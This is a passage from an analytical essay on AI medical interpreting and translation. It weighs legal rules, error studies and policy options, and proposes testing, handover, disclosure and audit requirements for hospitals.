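A qualified interpreter must also be able to work "without changes, omissions, or additions". Taken literally, this would disqualify most of the professionals in the Seattle and California clinics and every tool that researchers have tested. OCR declined to require certification because the standards for it are inconsistent and many languages have none. The rule therefore requires error-free interpreting without setting a minimum number of training hours or a maximum error rate.

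Its technical standards were also written for human interpreters. An interpreter working by phone must have a connection "without lags or irregular pauses". If this standard applied to software, LingualAI's delay of 9.7 seconds per message would surely violate it.

The language duties remained in force in late 2026, but patients' legal position had weakened. In June, HHS announced that a federal court had voided the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions. HHS still enforces the protections against national-origin discrimination, on which the language duties rest. In July, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. LeadingAge, an association of providers serving older people, concludes that individuals with disparate-impact claims now effectively have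 no recourse under Title VI.

An app that works well in Spanish and badly in Somali is a clear example of disparate impact. Somali speakers would now probably have to rely on the specific duties in the Section 1557 rule, such as offering an interpreter.

### Other laws and professional guidance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems largely by their intended use. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, or if its use is on a separate list, which includes triaging emergency patients but not interpreting consultations. Intended use also determines whether the EU's medical-device law covers software. The law applies if the manufacturer intends the software for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

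The strictest rules under both laws therefore probably don't apply to a tool that only interprets, but one that also tells patients which drugs they can combine is much closer to being a medical device. This gives vendors a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to stop their software from answering patients' questions. The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under its original timetable, the Act imposed that duty from August 2026.

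In England, 2018 NHS guidance on interpreting in primary care advised against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody could vouch for the translations' quality. Hospital trusts such as Stockport and Hillingdon now use live machine translation anyway. Brandenberger and colleagues explain that Canada's Charter of Rights guarantees an interpreter in legal proceedings but not in health care. They advise validating a tool's accuracy well enough that a reasonable physician with similar resources would consider it appropriate. Without agreed tests, that standard is little help to an individual doctor.

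Interpreters' organizations have mostly asked for conditions on the use of AI. In principles published in 2024, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, an American group, called for pat

 autonomy and safety, openness about a system's quality, and accountability for errors. These aims are reasonable, but a hospital can't use them to tell whether a particular app is good enough for a particular visit.

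### Human interpreters, with AI as a supplement

The most restrictive of the three main positions is that people should interpret and AI should at most assist them. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that replacing qualified interpreters with AI would normalize a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak English. In one example, a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom, an app translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. Lopez Vera argues that a professional interpreter would have clarified what the patient meant.

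The argument about standards is the strongest part of her case because it doesn't depend on this year's error rates. A hospital with a cheap app has less reason to hire interpreters, and patients who get the app instead can't easily tell how much accuracy they have lost.

The findings on training only partly support relying on professional interpreters. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made very few errors that could affect care, but many professionals have far less. One professional in California told a doctor that a patient had chest pain when the patient had said he didn't. The results for less common languages support relying on professionals more clearly, since software did worst in Somali, Burmese and Swahili.

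Lopez Vera's position is weakest on access, because she sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreting at all, and in many visits that is the choice. *When Patients and Providers Speak Different Languages* (Karliner, 2018) describes a 56-year-old Spanish-speaking woman who came to a clinic before a planned hysterectomy. Her record showed that she needed an interpreter, but nobody had booked one. The clinic had a telephone service, but the receiver was at the far end of the building and shared a line with the fax machine, so she and the interpreter couldn't hear each other. Her husband was unavailable. Eventually a Spanish-speaking medical assistant interpreted, and the doctor learned that the woman had symptoms of possible unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. The doctor postponed the operation for cardiac tests. The visit took more than 75 minutes instead of 30.

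This clinic nominally had professional interpreters already, as many others do. Brandenberger and colleagues cite a pediatric emergency department where staff used professional interpreters for only 15% of patients who didn't speak the local languages, although interpreters were available by phone around the clock. Banning AI would not have given the other patients a professional interpreter.

### Use graded by risk and language

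A second approach allows AI where the stakes are low and the evidence is good. Anyaegbuna and other Stanford researchers proposed such a system in February 2026, according to *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* in the trade publication Slator. For well-documented combinations of model and language, such as GPT-4o in Spanish, hospitals would skip the initial research and monitor performance over time. New applications, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text would need independent studies before hospitals used the tool with patients.

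The main advantage of this approach is that oversight can differ by language. The software tested in Seattle did far worse in Somali than in Spanish, so a single policy would be either too lax for Somali or needlessly strict for Spanish.

But the easier route may be too lenient. Nearly a quarter of the AI-translated Spanish discharge sheets in Seattle had an error that could affect care, even though Spanish was the software's best language. That software was a different system from GPT-4o, so a hospital should test the specific tool it means to buy. It should also test widely spoken languages, since the results in Chinese were poor.

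Risk can also change partway through a conversation. Nobody would have put the woman's preoperative visit in the highest risk category before she mentioned her heart symptoms. A hospital that uses appointment type to decide when AI can interpret needs a way to bring in a human interpreter if the risk rises during the visit.

Grading by language can leave the hardest cases until last. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Australian trial will initially cover 10 commonly spoken languages. This is a sensible place to start, but interpreters for those languages are usually the easiest to find.

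### Use where the alternative is a relative or nobody

The case for wide use starts from what patients get now. In the newspaper column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This doesn't quite follow. An emergency department may be a good place for AI because interpreters are so often missing there. An app that is better than no interpreter may still be worse than the interpreter already booked for a clinic appointment.

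The California figures support a better argument, which is that software could be much worse than a professional interpreter and still make fewer serious errors than a patient's son. Anyone who insists on professional quality in that visit has to explain who will provide it.

In the United States, though, the alternative to AI in this argument is something hospitals mostly aren't allowed to do. The Section 1557 rule forbids relying on unqualified adults to interpret except in emergencies or at the patient's request, and on children except in emergencies. A hospital shouldn't be able to justify using an app by its own failure to provide interpreters. Still, a patient who needs an interpreter now didn't cause that failure, and refusing her the app won't fix it.

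Language is a more serious problem for this position, because patients without an interpreter often speak the languages that software handles worst. An app that mistranslates fluently could leave them worse off than having no interpreter, since a doctor and patient who share no language at least know they haven't understood each other. According to Specialist Language Courses, a company that teaches medical English, researchers at Mass General Brigham and Harvard think AI may prove especially valuable in less common languages, where interpreters are scarce, but that research and oversight have to keep up with its use.

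The evidence best supports graded use, if a hospital grades by its own test results rather than by how common a language is. The argument for wide use holds in emergencies and while a patient waits for an interpreter. Karliner reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about one-way apps, which let only the clinician speak. For planned visits, Lopez Vera's worry about standards is more persuasive, because the hospital has time to book an interpreter.

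### Judging tools by what patients understand

The Stanford researchers also argue that hospitals should judge translations by "patient comprehension and safety, not merely linguistic accuracy". In a test, for example, a patient would read her translated discharge instructions and then answer questions about which behaviors are safe. The tool would pass if patients understood its translations about as well as those by certified human translators.

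This would catch failures that an accuracy score might miss. Urdu has no commonly used word for "vagina", and Google Translate produced a poetic phrase meaning "the channel where the menstrual blood flows". Brandenberger and colleagues thought many parents would hardly understand it. A translator might accept the phrase even if a parent couldn't say what the doctor was asking about.

The questions and their correct answers have to come from the doctor's original words. If the doctor wrote "every six hours" and the translation has "every four hours", a patient who answers "every four hours" has understood the translation. Researchers who took the correct answers from the translated sheet would mark her right and miss the translation error.

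Average comprehension scores can also hide rare errors. Suppose patients correctly answer 80% of questions about an accurate translation, and each sheet has ten questions, one per instruction. If the software reverses one instruction on every fifth sheet, 2% of the questions will be about a reversed instruction. Even if patients get all of those wrong, the average will fall only from 80% to 78.4%. A study that tolerated a five-point shortfall would pass the software, although one patient in five went home with a reversed instruction. The Stanford researchers want stricter thresholds for dangerous instructions, which would help if the test scored those questions separately.

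A tool could match human translators and still be unsafe. In Seattle, 59% of the professionally translated Chinese sheets had an error that could affect care.

The largest gap is in what patients tell clinicians. A patient can understand every word she hears while the doctor receives a badly distorted history. If the doctor asks about allergies and medicines but the app translates only the part about medicines, she will understand the question she hears and answer it correctly. Testing her comprehension won't reveal that the doctor now believes she has no allergies.

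Translating into English is probably harder for software than translating from it. Brandenberger and colleagues found that Google Translate was less accurate in that direction. It often confused "he", "she" and "it", frequently defaulting to the male pronoun, which could be dangerous when a mother is describing a sick daughter and a healthy son.

Hospitals could test the doctor's comprehension in the same way. A bilingual actor would play a patient with 20 fixed facts in her history, and the doctor would write down the history afterward. Evaluators would count the facts that were missing or wrong. The actor would then repeat the visit with a professional interpreter. Some facts would be missing only because the doctor never asked, so a third visit with an English-speaking actor would provide a baseline.

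Comprehension tests therefore complement error coding but can't replace it. Research on patients' views of these tools is also scarce. The Mass General Brigham and Harvard team used AI research assistants to search the literature and found that fewer than 0.4% of publications on AI in health care mentioned patients' perspectives, and none of those concerned interpreting.

### Limits that an average can't offset

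To set the safety gates that Hussein proposes, evaluators first define the tool's intended use, and clinicians decide which failures would be critical. His framework covers six areas:

- recognizing speech that matters clinically
- preserving its meaning
- fitting local clinical practice
- recognizing danger and passing the patient to a person
- whether patients understand what they hear and can act on it
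- governance

Hussein deliberately gives no universal thresholds, because an acceptable failure rate depends on the task. That is reasonable, but a hospital still has to choose a number. A limit of zero serious errors would rule out even the California professional interpreters, who made about one per visit.

Two limits would work better. First, one critical failure on a test script full of allergies, doses, negations and warning signs would block approval until the vendor had fixed the problem and the tool had passed a new script. Second, the tool's rate of serious errors in ordinary visits could be no higher than that of well-trained interpreters under the same coding rules. For emergencies with no interpreter, the tool would be compared with relatives or no help, and the limit could be looser.

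Like Hussein's gates, these two limits are untested. There is better evidence for the danger of relying on averages, which Wu and colleagues showed in their comparison of three tools.

### The requirements

In the table, evidence is "direct" if researchers observed the problem in AI translation, and "analogy" if they observed it in human interpreting or in how hospitals arrange it. Even direct evidence shows only that a problem exists. Nobody has yet tested whether these requirements make patients safer.

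| Finding | Requirement | How to verify it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same software made errors that could affect care in 7% of Spanish sections and 92% of Somali ones. | Approve each tool separately for each language pair, direction and task. | Bilingual coders grade a test for each combination. | Direct |
| Tools with similar average scores differed in how often they produced harmful content. | Set limits on serious errors that no average can offset. | Run a script of dangerous content, then code a sample of ordinary visits. | Direct |
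| Interpreters omitted or altered half of what doctors said about prognosis, and their help spoiled dementia tests. | Name the conversations that need a human interpreter. | Compare the list with records of who interpreted. | Analogy |
| A clinic's telephone interpreters were inaudible in the exam room. | Provide a handover to a qualified interpreter within minutes. | Make unannounced test calls from each room, including at night. | Analogy |
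| Interpreters added information and answered for patients without telling the doctor. | Have the software mark every clarification or addition openly, in both languages. | Ask it questions that it could easily answer itself. | Analogy |
| Patients who watched simulated visits preferred a person for complex or emotional conversations. | Tell patients that AI is interpreting, and let them refuse. | Ask a sample of patients, in their own languages, what staff told them. | Direct, from 23 patients |
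| Clinicians rated relatives' interpreting as highly as professionals'. | Keep recordings, and have bilingual coders audit a sample. | Check that the sample includes every approved language. | Analogy |
| Incident reports rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present. | Record the language, the interpreter or tool, and the software version. | Review reports about patients with limited English. | Analogy |
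| Extra documents improved one system's translations in only one of three languages. | Retest every approved language after each update. | Run the same confidential test on the old and new versions. | Direct |
| Speakers who checked their own transcripts missed 34 of 89 misinterpretations. | Train clinicians in which errors they can and can't detect. | Plant errors in simulated visits and count how many clinicians catch. | Direct |
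| One department used interpreters for 15% of the patients who needed them, despite a 24-hour phone service. | Track whether the tool replaces interpreters, relatives or nobody. | Compare the use of each, by language, before and after the tool arrives. | Analogy |

### Conversations that need a person

A sensible list would include consent to surgery, news of a serious diagnosis, end-of-life decisions, dementia tests, suicide risk assessments, and any conversation about abuse. It would also include every language for which the hospital hasn't approved a tool.

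The error studies support this list less firmly than they seem to. They show that interpreters struggle with these conversations, but that doesn't prove software would do worse. An app might relay a bleak prognosis more faithfully than an interpreter who wants to spare the family. The better reason to use a person is that nobody has adequately tested the software in these conversations, and an error may be impossible to undo. If good tests appear, the hospital should revisit the list.

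The Mass General Brigham and Harvard researchers recommend that advisory boards including patients and professional interpreters oversee high-risk uses. Such a board could draw up the list of those uses. Patients are a useful addition because interpreters have a financial interest in a long list and hospital managers have a financial interest in a short one.

### A handover that works

Staff need to be able to reach a human interpreter from the room they are in, in the patient's language, at the hour when they need help. The clinic with the shared fax line showed that a button marked "interpreter" is not enough. The hospital also has to set a time limit for connecting, such as five minutes for nine calls out of ten, and publish the results for each language, because an average for all calls would mostly reflect calls in Spanish.

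Vendors have begun to sell AI and human interpreting together. Pennic (2026), in *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models*, reports that Equiti is combining immediate AI interpreting with Martti's network of human interpreters, which covers more than 250 languages. This could considerably shorten the handover from AI to a human interpreter. A hospital should still time the handover, because a network that covers a language may not have an interpreter available when one is needed.

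When the interpreter joins, the doctor should go back over allergies, drugs and the main symptoms. Otherwise the interpreter will build on any errors the app made. The Section 1557 rule already requires something similar in emergencies, where the qualified interpreter who arrives must confirm or supplement what a relative interpreted.

### Telling the patient

The HHS Office for Civil Rights recommends warning patients that a machine translation may contain errors when the translation doesn't need human review. It repeated this advice in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health care organizations. It would be odd to warn patients about a low-risk leaflet but not about live machine interpreting of their symptoms.

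Brandenberger and colleagues advise clinicians to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives, even when no alternative is available. They also want hospitals to provide another option for patients who decline the app. Without one, patients must choose between the app and no language help, which is hardly a free choice.

If the app translates the explanation of its own risks, a patient whose language it handles badly may agree without understanding them. Professional translators should therefore prepare the explanation in advance, with a recorded version for people who can't read.

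### Recordings, audits and incident reports

Flores's team proposed auditing recordings of interpreters in 2003, and auditing suits software even better because an app already processes everything people say. Auditors need the original audio, the transcripts in both languages, and the software version. If they had only the English transcript, they would miss the same errors the doctor missed.

Recordings also create a privacy risk. Lopez Vera warns that many commercial tools send speech to outside servers, where companies might keep it or use it for other purposes, and that patients may not know this. Brandenberger and colleagues advise hospitals that plan to keep using a tool to obtain a private version that meets their security standards. A hospital could also delete recordings after a fixed period unless auditors or an incident report had flagged them.

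Some patients will refuse to be recorded, and refusal rates may differ by language. In Seattle, half of the Somali patients researchers approached for a recorded study declined. If Somali patients refused as often when an app was audited, auditors would learn least about one of the languages in which software has performed worst. Simulated visits with Somali-speaking actors could fill part of the gap.

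Incident reports would reveal some errors that a random sample misses, but only if someone notices them. Patients should be able to report problems in their own language and without using the app they are reporting.

### Training clinicians for software

Karliner's advice for working with an interpreter is to speak in short units, avoid jargon, watch the patient and use teach-back. Most of this should carry over to software, but the advice about short units needs more care because Google Translate did best on passages of medium length. A doctor used to giving an interpreter a few words at a time may give the software too little context.

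Clinicians also need to learn not to judge interpreting by how smooth it sounds. A simulated visit with planted errors would teach this better than a lecture, because each clinician would see which errors they had missed.

### Sharing the cost of testing

Few hospitals can do all of this alone. Comparing one tool with interpreters takes thousands of coded utterances, and a hospital might need to test a dozen languages and retest after each update. A small rural hospital might have no bilingual coders, yet its patients may need the tool most.

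The Stanford researchers propose registering validation studies in a public database modeled on ClinicalTrials.gov. Small hospitals could then use results that others had paid for, and vendors would find it harder to publish only their successes. The database would need to record each tool's version, since a result for last year's model may not apply to the one now on sale. Each hospital would still have to test its own handover, microphones and rooms, because a national database would not reveal local faults such as the clinic's interpreter line running through the fax machine.
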